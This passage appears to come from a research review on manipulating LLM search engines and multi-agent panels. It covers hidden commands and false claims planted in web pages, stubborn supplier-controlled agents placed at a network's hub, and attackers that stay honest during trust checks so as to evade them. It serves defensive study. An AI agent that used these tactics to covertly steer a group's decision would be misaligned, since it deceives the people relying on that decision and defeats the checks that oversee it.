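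*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models the dilemma with two sellers. Suppose two glove suppliers share a market worth 100 a month. An attack costs 5 and has a 50% chance of success. If only one attack succeeds, that supplier takes the whole market. If both succeed, the assistant's advice becomes so poor that the market shrinks to 40, which they share. The table shows each supplier's average monthly payoff, with A's first.

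| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 50, 50 | 25, 70 |
| A attacks | 70, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Supplier A earns more by attacking, whether B refrains (70 instead of 50) or attacks (37.5 instead of 25), and the same is true for B. Both therefore attack and earn 37.5 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had refrained.

The suppliers may hold back if they compete every month and each threatens to attack forever once the other does. Attacking first then gains 20 in the first month and loses 12.5 in every later month. Holding back is the better choice if a supplier values each month's income at about 62% or more of the previous month's. Hu assumes that each supplier can see whether the other attacked. Real suppliers see only clues such as their rankings, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

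A partial defence can encourage attacks. Suppose the suppliers value each month at 60% of the one before, and attacks succeed 90% of the time. The threshold for restraint is then about 58%, so neither supplier attacks, because a war between two such effective attackers would ruin the market. If the assistant's developer cuts the success rate to 50%, the threshold rises to 62% and attacking becomes worthwhile. Cutting the success rate to 20% lowers the threshold to 45% and restores restraint, provided attacks have a fixed cost. Hu shows that weak attacks that cost almost nothing can remain profitable even when they rarely succeed.

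Later experiments support part of the dilemma. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that sellers who adopted the best optimisation methods early gained a lot, but the gain shrank towards zero as everyone adopted them. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), when 80% of competitors were also optimising, pages that used a single method were less prominent than unoptimised pages had been without competition. Pages that stayed unoptimised lost prominence too. But the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cautions that Nestaas and colleagues' experiments do not establish what would happen on the open web. Their main tests directed the search engines to a site the researchers controlled.

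Separating data from instructions would remove only some of the incentive to attack. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, or mark those instructions so that the model can tell them from retrieved text. But these defenses may not stop attacks that use false claims instead of commands. Nestaas and colleagues used such claims to get language models to choose a particular news service, wildly exaggerating its merits and its competitors' faults.

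Researchers have considered two other defences. Developers could have separate copies of the model read different pages and then combine their answers, which limits any one page's influence. This suits factual questions, where honest pages should agree, but it is unclear how it would work when each page promotes a different product. The assistant could also show which page led to each recommendation. But a command on one page can promote a product on another, and in 80% of the successful attacks of this kind on Bing, the answer did not mention the page that contained the command.

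### Selling influence openly

An assistant's operator could instead let suppliers buy influence openly. Suppose it reserves one labelled place in each answer for an advertiser, and three suppliers value that place at $8, $5 and $3. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, here $5. The winner's own bid does not affect the price it pays, so each supplier does best by bidding what the place is worth to it. The operator could also auction influence over the recommendation itself, for example by raising from 30% to 40% the chance that the assistant recommends the winner's gloves.

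As with VCG payments for raters, the auction favours the supplier with the most profit at stake rather than the one with the best gloves. If the winner's influence costs the hospital an average of $6 in worse purchases, the operator should refuse bids below $6. The first supplier would still win, but it would pay $6, which the operator could pass on to the hospital. An operator that keeps the money has little reason to set such a minimum, since it would lose revenue whenever no bid met it.

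Open sales also compete with covert manipulation. If a GEO vendor can deliver the same influence for $2, no supplier will pay $5 for a labelled place. An auction therefore works only alongside checks and penalties that make covert influence more expensive.

### Releasing a model to change the rules

A participant can also influence a market by adding an option that nobody ends up using. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) call this the Poisoned Apple effect in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*. In their setup, two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain for them. A regulator knows which models are available, predicts what the parties will do under each possible set of rules, and picks the fairest rules.

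In the main example, four models are available at first. Under the regulator's chosen rules, the fairness score is 1.00, Alice earns 0.49, and Bob earns 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can also use. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would use the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which neither party uses the new model and fairness is 0.990. But Alice's earnings rise to 0.52, while Bob's fall to 0.46.

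The regulator accepts this partly because its fairness score barely registers small inequalities. The score for a bargain that gives Alice a share p is

1 − 4(p − 0.5)²,

so a 54–46 split still scores about 0.994.

To see how often this might happen, Shapira and colleagues used results from 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion, played by 13 older language models. They took every group of these models, added each missing model in turn, and recalculated the outcome. Many additions helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and neither party used the added model.

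Giving the regulator the power to ban one model raised the share of Poisoned Apple cases from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where the regulator maximised fairness. In the example, banning the fifth model would restore the original outcome, but a regulator with a single ban may already be using it on another model and would have to lift that ban to block the new one. The effect eventually weakened as the regulator gained more bans. Shapira and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider the rules and the available models together.

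The simulations count cases in which either party gained, without accounting for who would have released the model or what it would have cost to develop, so they do not show how often a company could profit from this tactic. The company would also have to predict the regulator's response and its competitors' choices. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the effect in a real market.

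## How one stubborn agent can move a whole group's opinion

The agents on the purchasing assistant's panel discuss a decision before they vote, and a supplier may have provided one of the agents. If that agent never changes its mind while the others do, the panel can end up close to that agent's position, even though the agent has only one vote.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in 1990 of how people in a group influence one another. It represents an opinion as a number, which here runs from 0 (reject the supplier's gloves) to 1 (buy them). After each round of messages, agent i's next opinion is

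bᵢ(t + 1) = g sᵢ + (1 − g) a bᵢ(t) + (1 − g)(1 − a) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t).

The term *g* sᵢ pulls the agent back towards its initial opinion, sᵢ, and the weight *g* is its stubbornness. The middle term keeps some of its current opinion, bᵢ(t), and how much it keeps depends on *a*. The last term is a weighted average of the current opinions of its neighbours, the agents whose messages it receives. The weight it gives to neighbour j is wᵢⱼ, and these weights add up to 1.

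Suppose an agent started at 0, has since moved to 0.4, and now hears neighbours whose average opinion is 0.8. If g is 0.1 and a is 0.5, its next opinion is 0.1 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.54.

Now suppose five agents all hear one another. The supplier's agent stays at 1 throughout. The other four start at 0, give each neighbour a weight of 1/4, and give no weight to their own current opinion. They always share the same opinion, x, which stops changing when

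x = (1 − g)(1/4 + 3x/4), and so x = (1 − g) / (4 − 3(1 − g)).

If the four other agents have no stubbornness, the supplier's agent wins them over completely and their opinion, x, settles at 1. It reaches 0.25 after one round, 0.44 after two and 0.94 after ten. With a stubbornness of 0.1 it settles at about 0.69, and with 0.5 it settles at 0.2. With eight other agents instead of four and a stubbornness of 0.1, it settles at about 0.53.

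Most of this influence is indirect. When the other four agents settle at 0.69, only about 0.23 of that comes directly from the supplier's agent. The remaining 0.47 or so comes from each other's opinions, which the supplier's agent has already partly shaped.

This is why a robust aggregation rule gives little protection after a discussion. Before the discussion, the five agents' mean opinion is 0.2 and the median is 0. Afterward, with g at 0.1, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.69. A median limits the effect of one extreme opinion, but here the supplier's agent has already changed the other four. If each agent votes for the gloves when its opinion is above 0.5, the group votes unanimously for them whenever g is below 0.2.

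The equation does not include an agent's motive. An agent that refused to give way because it knew about a failed batch of gloves would move the panel just as far, so a hospital that removed every stubborn agent would lose some of its best-informed ones.

### How well the equation fits language models

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues tested the equation on groups of language models. They had in mind an open system, where one provider might configure its agent to push the group's decision in the provider's favour. Abedini describes this scenario in *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a release on the German science news service idw.

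In this setting, the attacker can give its own agent any instructions. It cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions, change who talks to whom or speak out of turn, and it does not know the others' private instructions or initial opinions. All the agents run on language models of similar ability, so the attacker's only advantages are its agent's persistence and persuasive manner.

The experiments used groups of four, six or eight agents, each with one attacker. The groups discussed 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning and 100 about which software tool suited a task. Each agent first answered alone, then in each of ten rounds read its neighbours' messages and reported a probability for each answer. The experimenters assigned the attacker a random wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer. Since the attacker had no stake in the answer, the tests show what persistence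 can achieve, but not when a self-interested supplier would choose to use it.

Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation's weights afterwards to the probabilities that the agents had reported; the agents themselves never used the equation. Across six language models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the fitted equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in opinions. When they fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it explained between 77% and 97%. In both tests, the equation did worst on the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B. Predicting the last three rounds may be a fairly easy test, because opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds.

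*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also found that most of its simulated dialogues were consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but dialogues between Mistral Large agents fitted it poorly. The agents' estimated openness to their peers averaged above 80%, which implies little stubbornness.

### Why the centre of the network matters

The topology, or pattern of who can send messages to whom, changes how much one agent can influence the group. In a star, one agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which do not hear one another. If the supplier's agent is the hub of a five-agent star and the others have a stubbornness of 0.1, each leaf settles at 0.9 because it hears only the supplier's agent. If the supplier's agent is a leaf instead, the hub settles at 0.57 and the other leaves at 0.52. When all five agents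 hear one another, the other four settle at 0.69.

Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds for any group of three or more if the honest agents share the same settings. They also show that adding members barely reduces the influence of an attacker at the hub. If agents weight all their neighbours equally, the influence of an attacker anywhere else shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With an attacker at the hub, the leaves still settle at 0.9, however many there are.

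The experiments produced the same ranking. Abedini and colleagues tested groups of six agents on questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when no attacker was present. Honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one 65% of the time when the attacker was at the hub, 33% when everyone heard everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at a leaf. The ranking held across the model families, although some families were much easier to mislead than others.

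Many multi-agent systems are star-shaped networks, with a coordinating agent at the center that hands out the work and collects the results. A biased agent does less damage at the edge of such a network than at the center, so a hospital that accepts agents from suppliers should run the coordinator itself. The suppliers' agents can still contribute what they know from the edge.

### Three ways to protect a group

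The equation suggests making honest agents harder to move, adding more of them, or giving the attacker's messages less weight. Each has a cost.

Raising stubbornness from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the supplier's influence in the five-agent example from 0.69 to 0.2. An agent can also give more weight, a, to its current opinion. If the four honest agents have a stubbornness of 0.1 and a rises from 0 to 0.5, they settle at 0.53, the same result as doubling their number. If stubbornness is zero, the agents still reach the attacker's position, only more slowly. Abedini and colleagues suggest that developers could get these effects by giving agents stricter instructions, having them check verified databases, or telling them to examine a peer's claim before accepting it.

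But stubborn agents are slower to correct honest mistakes. Suppose four agents correctly start at 1 and a fifth mistakenly starts at 0. If all five have a stubbornness of 0.1, the mistaken agent ends at 0.73. If all five have a stubbornness of 0.5, it ends at 0.44 and still votes the wrong way.

In the experiments, honest agents generally resisted the attacker better when they were instructed to be more stubborn or more persuasive. Making them more persuasive, which reduces the attacker's weight in the equation, helped most consistently. Ministral improved only modestly, possibly because such a small model could not keep behaving as instructed.

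Adding agents takes more computing time. Going from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, but did not cancel the advantage of being at the hub. Adding agents also helps only if the attacker's share of attention falls as the group grows. If the supplier's agent keeps a quarter of everyone's attention, perhaps by writing the most confident messages, 400 honest agents settle at 0.69, the same as four would. In an open marketplace, the supplier may also control some of the added agents.

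Honest agents can give the attacker less weight and still take one another's opinions into account. If they cut the weight of the supplier's agent from 0.25 to 0.05, their opinions settle at 0.31 instead of 0.69. However, it is hard to identify which agent should get less weight.

### Trust scores, and attackers that earn them

Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner score each agent on questions whose answers the owner already knew. The score depended only on the answers the agent gave before hearing from the others. The owner then attached the score to the agent's messages and told the recipients to follow the answer with the most trusted support, even if a simple majority preferred another.

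In the warm-up version, agents answered ten test questions and each agent's score was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. These scores never changed. In the version with random checks, every agent started at 0.5 and the owner adjusted the scores after a random 20% of the real questions. A combined version started with the warm-up and then added the checks.

They also tried an adaptive attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and started misleading the group only afterwards. This was a worst case, because the attacker knew when the warm-up took place. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded, averaged over the three network positions and both sets of questions.

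| Language model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against an attacker that misled from the start, the warm-up helped every model and random checks helped all but MiniMax. Against the adaptive attacker, frozen scores were much worse than no defence, because the other agents had instructions to follow whoever scored well. Abedini and colleagues call the combined version an effective countermeasure. It undid most of that damage, but the attacker still succeeded more often than with no defence on three of the five models, all except Ministral and Qwen3.

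These tests covered only a very stubborn and persuasive attacker facing moderately stubborn and persuasive defenders. The defence also needs a central owner with a supply of questions whose answers it can check, which an open system may not have. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement changes the setting they started from.

A self-interested supplier could get around the scores without knowing when the tests take place, by having its agent answer every question honestly except those about its own gloves. Accuracy-based weights for raters have the same weakness. Abedini and colleagues leave attackers that target only specific decisions to future work. A supplier would naturally choose this strategy, since it gains nothing from spoiling decisions about other products.

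### Small minorities that overturn a convention

Groups of agents sometimes settle on conventions, which agents follow because they do better when they all do the same thing. The panel's agents might all quote prices without delivery charges. A supplier with cheap gloves and expensive delivery would benefit from that convention, and might enter several agents that stick to it whatever the others do.

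In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied such committed minorities with a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last few interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Groups of 24 nevertheless settled on a single name.

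When only two names were available, individual agents showed no clear initial preference between them, but the groups usually settled on the same one. Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that already agreed on one name and added committed agents, which always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each name.

| Language model | Group size | To overturn the favoured name | To overturn the other name |
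|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. The 2% figure represents one agent in a group of 48 and comes from only three runs. All four language models are also now old. Still, the variation in thresholds suggests that no single percentage can serve as a safety margin, because the threshold depends on the language model and on which convention the attacker promotes.

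The Friedkin–Johnsen model cannot reproduce these thresholds because it updates opinions only by taking weighted averages. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, prove that such an update has no tipping point. In their simulations, the majority's opinion rose smoothly as the committed share went from 5% to 40%. In the naming game, by contrast, a minority just below the threshold leaves the group divided, while a slightly larger one converts everybody. The model may therefore suit a panel weighing a purchase, but it could badly misjudge how many agents a supplier needs to change a convention.

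Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that thresholds also differ greatly between pairs of conventions. In simulated groups based on a DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% was enough to replace one word for an emotion with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. An attacker could sometimes avoid a high threshold by first moving the group to a third word that was easier to establish, though fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total minority than the direct change. Even so, a convention that withstands one rival may be easy to overturn by way of another.

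The position of committed agents in a network also affects how many are needed to change a convention. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents. They based the agents' choices on earlier measurements by Flint and others of how four language models choose between two words after every possible recent history. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median minority needed to change the convention was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least-connected ones.

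Developers may overestimate a group's resistance if they test it with every agent able to meet every other. In groups running Microsoft's Phi-4, randomly placed committed agents had to make up a median of 29% of the group to overturn the favoured word under those conditions, but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 24% when any agent could meet any other and 31% with four neighbours, so Passaro and colleagues caution against generalising from four models.

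A group's opinion can also shift without any committed agents. City St George's, a university in London, reported in 2026 that simulated populations sometimes settled on a word that their members had disfavoured. A supplier that promoted such a word might get credit, or blame, for a change that would have happened anyway.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation includes agents' opinions and weights but not their arguments. A test report and an empty boast have the same effect if they come from agents with the same opinion and weight. In practice, a good argument might give its sender more weight, but the equation cannot predict this before someone has observed the discussion and fitted the weights. It is therefore a poor guide to how far an insider trained to choose its arguments well could move the group.

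Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, argue that discussion in words gives a minority more influence than the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change predicts. They had 50 agents, all running Llama 3.2, discuss four political topics for ten rounds, with opinions scored from −2 to 2. Up to ten agents stayed fixed at 2, while the rest started between −1 and 1. On AI safety regulation, ten fixed agents moved the others by an average of 1.49 points, while the model predicted 0.47.

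Part of this gap arises because the researchers set the stubbornness in the equation at 0.5 instead of estimating it from the discussions. With a stubbornness of 0.05, the equation also gives a shift of 1.49 after ten rounds. But lowering the stubbornness is not enough to make the equation fit, because with only two fixed agents the same value gives a shift of 0.53, while the language models moved by just 0.25.

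Berjawi and colleagues also found that the other agents' explanations came to resemble those of the fixed agents, even where opinions had shifted only moderately. They warn that an auditor who read only the messages could overestimate how much the group agreed. This is plausible, but they measured wording and opinions on different scales, so it is hard to tell which converged more.

On some topics, opinions shifted even with no fixed agents in the group. Opinions on vaccine mandates, for example, rose by 0.66. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, examined this kind of drift in groups of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. They added a term to the equation that pulls every agent towards an opinion set by the language model and the topic. The term reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.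 Accounting for stubbornness barely improved the predictions, and the fitted weight on an agent's initial opinion never exceeded 0.04.

This result seems to conflict with that of Abedini and colleagues, possibly because the two experiments began differently. Abedini's honest agents started from their own answers, so their initial opinion largely matched the language model's. Probine and colleagues assigned their agents opinions at the start, and the agents drifted away from them even though the prompts kept repeating them. A hospital that tells its agent to care about price may therefore find that the instruction does little to stop the agent from drifting. A supplier would find it easier to move agents toward the language model's own leaning than away from it.

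Probine and colleagues acknowledge that the added term may also capture effects of the prompts or of how they measured opinions. Their Llama 3.1 agents gave neighbours' opinions very little weight, between 0.004 and 0.036, while Berjawi's Llama 3.2 agents changed their opinions a lot. The set-ups may explain some of this difference, because Berjawi's agents saw everyone's position and reasons in every round, while Probine's saw only a sample of posts. How far one stubborn agent can move a group may therefore depend on both the language model and how the developer presents the messages.

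Opinions can also change as they pass between agents. Akbar and colleagues stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. One language model turned the number into a comment, and a separate step turned the comment back into a number for the listeners. The 20 agents discussed transport policy in an invented town, a topic on which no language model should have had a view. When the agents had almost no stubbornness, they should have agreed on about 0.5. Groups using GPT-5.4 did, but even without any attempt at manipulation, groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and groups using Llama 4 Scout at 0.01.

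A small distortion can add up when agents pass on the distorted opinions they receive. Suppose the agents start at 0.5 and adopt the opinions they receive, but each opinion arrives 0.02 lower than it was sent. After 20 rounds they are at 0.1. With a stubbornness of 0.1, they give their initial opinion a weight of 0.1 in every round and never fall below 0.32. Akbar and colleagues saw the same protection in simulations. Groups with stubborn members ended close to the predicted opinions with all four language models tested. The agents were programmed to update this way, so the result shows how stubbornness limits distortion, but not how stubborn language models are without that programming.

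## Experiments that place a biased agent in a team of language models

The attackers in Abedini and colleagues' experiments defended wrong answers picked at random. Other researchers give an agent a consistent bias, such as a preference for men over women, and measure how much of it reaches the team's result. They mostly study social bias because tests for it already exist, but similar methods could measure a bias towards one supplier's products.

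### Teams that answer questions about stereotypes

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, gave teams of language models multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype. In one, the models must say who got very drunk on an office outing, although the text gives no evidence either way. The correct answer is always "Unknown", and each of the other two relies on a stereotype. The researchers took 1,100 questions from the BBQ benchmark and converted 1,508 items from each of two others, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, to the same format.

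Each agent represented a social group or stayed neutral. In the "rival groups" setting, the agents represented the two groups that the question was about. Each agent first answered alone, then read the other's answer and reasons and could change its own answer, for up to four turns. Under cooperation, the agents looked for the best shared answer. Under debate, they challenged each other's reasoning. Under competition, each argued for its own group's answer.

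The main score, robustness, is the share of conversations whose final outputs contain no stereotype. Three other measures follow the bias through a conversation. Emergence is the turn at which the first biased answer appears. Propagation is the share of agents that switch to a biased answer they have already seen, out of those that could. Amplification is the number of biased agents at a given turn divided by the number at the start. If one of four agents starts out biased and another then copies it, propagation is 1/3, because three agents could have switched, and amplification is 2.

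The table shows robustness on BBQ in the 2025 version of the experiment, in which teams had two agents and nobody attacked them.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1 mini, rival groups | GPT-4.1 mini, neutral | Llama 3.1 8B, rival groups | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | Qwen 2.5 7B, rival groups | Qwen 2.5 7B, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.758 | 0.913 | 0.540 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.901 |
| Cooperation | 0.706 | 0.915 | 0.364 | 0.550 | 0.704 | 0.896 |
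| Debate | 0.594 | 0.906 | 0.375 | 0.573 | 0.749 | 0.889 |
| Competition | 0.115 | 0.858 | 0.176 | 0.503 | 0.296 | 0.844 |

Competition between rival groups did by far the most damage. These agents were not told to use stereotypes, only to represent a group and argue for its answer, so they are the closest match here to a panel of competing suppliers' agents. Competition also produced the lowest scores on the other two benchmarks. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family.

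When agents running GPT-4.1 mini represented rival groups on BBQ, more than 86% of the biases appeared in their first answers, before they had read any messages. Few agents then copied a biased answer, and the number of biased agents fell slightly as the conversation went on. Competing agents were less likely to start out biased or to copy each other, but they were also less likely to give up a biased answer.

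### What the robustness score measures

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that teams are generally less robust than single agents. How much of this difference is real depends on what counts as a team's final output. The formula in their 2026 revision counts a team as robust only if every agent ends with an unbiased answer, so the score falls as a team grows, even if no agent influences another. For example, if four independent agents each avoid bias 86.4% of the time, all four avoid it only about 56% of the time (0.864⁴).

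The 2025 version also describes combining the agents' answers by majority vote and breaking ties at random. With two agents, this carries no such penalty. If each independently avoids bias with probability p, both do so with probability p², and exactly one does so with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the unbiased answer wins half the time. The team therefore avoids bias with probability

p² + p(1 − p) = p,

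the same as an agent working alone.

The single-agent figure is also a flawed baseline in the rival-groups setting, because the single agent represented both groups at once, while each member of a team represented only one. A team's lower score may therefore come from dividing the two points of view between agents and not from their discussion. Neutral agents provide a cleaner comparison. With GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen, neutral teams on BBQ scored about the same as a single agent unless they competed. On StereoSet, cooperation raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 0.769 to 0.828. Llama's neutral teams did worse than a single agent on all three benchmarks, but their scores on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

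### Telling some agents to take sides

Before the attack, all the agents were neutral. The researchers then instructed randomly chosen ones to favour or disfavour a named group, promising rewards if they got that view to prevail and penalties if they failed. They counted the attack as successful if the team's final outputs followed the instruction, and it succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Robustness fell as the number of attacked agents rose. With GPT-4o mini, robustness stayed fairly stable across team sizes. With Llama 3.1 8B, two attacked agents caused a clear drop, even in a team of 16.

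That drop could occur even if the bias did not spread. If every agent must end unbiased, one attacked agent that follows its instruction makes the team fail, even if the other 15 ignore it. A stable score is equally hard to interpret, because the attacked agents may have refused the instruction. Scoring only the 14 unattacked agents would show how far the bias spread.

*Corrupting Ties* (2026) inserts the biased decision directly, which avoids the problem of attacker agents disobeying their instructions. The chosen agent's answer is set to "True" for every man and "False" for every woman, whatever their profiles, with a biased justification. The experiments do this to between one and four agents in networks of five shapes. Comparing each run with one that uses the same random seeds but no inserted decision separates the planted bias from any the models already had.

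### Warnings, planted memories and extra neutral agents

Nguyen and colleagues tried five defences against their attack, four of which follow an earlier study by Peigné and colleagues. A passive warning told agents to be alert to suspicious messages, and an active warning also told them to alert other agents. A passive planted memory showed an agent rejecting a biased claim, and an active planted memory showed it warning others as well. The fifth defence added neutral agents to the team.

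All five improved robustness, except with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding neutral agents worked best, while the ranking of the other four depended on the language model. Llama's robustness stayed between 0.03 and 0.06, and the number of biased agents could almost double during the discussion. The published chart rescales Llama's scores to between 0.4 and 0.5 to fit them beside the others, so a reader who misses the note could overestimate Llama's robustness about tenfold.

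The warnings may have focused on the wrong threat. They covered attempts to override the agents' safety rules, but not a colleague with a biased opinion. A more specific warning might work better. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread when one agent openly persuades another to adopt them, and found that they did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

Adding neutral agents also works partly because it adds neutral votes. Suppose the team decides by majority vote and two of its four agents favour the supplier. Adding two neutral agents turns a 2–2 tie into a 4–2 defeat for the supplier without changing anyone's mind. If success required every agent to end unbiased, adding agents could help only by persuading the attacked ones to drop their bias.

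An attacker that can also add agents can undo most of this defence with only a few. In the earlier Friedkin–Johnsen example, four extra honest agents lowered the group's final opinion from 0.69 to 0.53. If the supplier then adds one more agent of its own, the eight honest agents settle at 0.67, because the supplier's share of each one's attention rises from 1/8 to 2/9. Adding neutral agents therefore helps mainly when the hospital controls who joins the panel.

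### Raising one group or lowering the other

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately who gained from a bias and who lost, which a single robustness score cannot show. The agents predicted which students would fail a course, using public records of 395 students of mathematics and 649 students of Portuguese. The researchers told some agents to favour either women or men in borderline cases while staying accurate and keeping the preference secret.

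Let b be a group's predicted failure rate without the biased instruction and r its rate with it. The measure, which Wu and colleagues call Favor Bias Strength, is

(b − r for the favoured group) + (r − b for the other group).

The first bracket is uplift and the second is suppression. If predicted failures fall from 30% to 20% among women and rise from 30% to 34% among men, uplift is 0.10, suppression is 0.04 and the total is 0.14. The measure excludes any existing gap because it compares the system's predictions with those it makes without the instruction.

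Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements. The simplest had only a prediction agent. The second added an explanation agent, which first summarised patterns in the data for the prediction agent. The largest also added a conventional statistical model, which had no biased instructions, and a judge agent. If the statistical model and the prediction agent agreed on whether a student would pass, the system used the model's estimate. If they disagreed, it asked the judge.

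The table shows the results for mathematics students when the instruction favoured women. The first column of figures comes from the two-agent arrangement, and the others come from the arrangement with the statistical model. The "sum" is the total of the shifts from biasing each of the three agents separately.

| Language model | Prediction agent biased, two agents | Prediction agent biased, with statistical model | Sum of three separate shifts | All three agents biased |
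|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Results differed widely between models. With Gemini 3, biasing the prediction agent shifted the gap between women and men by almost 48 percentage points. Wu and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as staying near zero in almost all conditions, although its largest shift was 16.5 points. A low figure may mean that the model ignored the instruction to be biased, so it is little evidence of how the model would respond to another agent's bias.

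The statistical model cut the effect of a biased prediction agent by an average of 74%. This is the most encouraging result for a hospital, which could check its panel's recommendations against a simple model of price and delivery records. The protection weakened when all the agents were biased. With Gemini 3, the shift was then 0.366, compared with 0.497 when both agents were biased and there was no statistical model.

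Wu and colleagues report that biasing every agent can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of biasing each agent separately. The table clearly supports this only for Gemini 3. The difference for GPT-5.4 is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and for the other three models the combined effect was smaller than the sum. With two agents and no statistical model, even Gemini 3's combined shift of 0.497 was well below the sum of 0.704.

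How cases reach the judge may explain Gemini 3's jump. A biased prediction agent sends more students to the judge by disagreeing with the statistical model, but an honest judge can still reject its predictions. A biased judge has few cases to decide if the prediction agent is honest. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates the disagreements and the judge settles them in the same group's favour. A supplier that controls only one agent would lack this advantage, so a hospital should not get its prediction agent and its judge from the same supplier.

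The stronger effects came mainly from leniency towards the favoured group, and less from harshness towards the other. An auditor who looked only for students marked down unfairly could therefore miss most of the bias. Likewise, a supplier's agent could rate its own gloves higher in close cases without criticising its rivals' gloves, and the rivals would still lose the order.

The instruction to favour women worked better on the mathematics data, while the instruction to favour men worked better on the Portuguese data. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the groups' pass rates, but two datasets are too few to test that explanation.

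### A bias that no message mentions

When a biased agent states its opinion, the other agents can reject it. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias can spread without any agent stating it. The researchers gave the first of six agents a cue that was seemingly unrelated to the idea they wanted to promote but shifted the language model's preferences towards it. The agents then passed messages along a chain. The researchers discarded the fewer than 1% of conversations that named the idea and asked every agent for its favourite animal.

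With Qwen 2.5 7B and "lion" as the target, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the model normally did, averaged over ten cues. The effect weakened at each step, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often as normal. Random cues also raised the rate, perhaps because any odd conversation changes what a model says next. The first agent named the lion about 20 times as often with the chosen cues as with random ones, and the sixth agent about twice as often.

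Across ten animals, the chosen cues differed significantly from random ones at almost every step up to the third agent. At the sixth agent, they differed significantly for only three animals. Letting replies travel back along the chain made no significant difference.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. The researchers gave a chain of three agents 684 questions about common misconceptions and compared cues chosen to make the model more truthful with cues chosen to make it less so. Accuracy under the two kinds of cue differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point at the first agent and 0.4 at the third. Both kinds left the agents less accurate than the 78.7% the model achieved with neutral instructions, so the conversation itself reduced accuracy more than the direction of the cue did.

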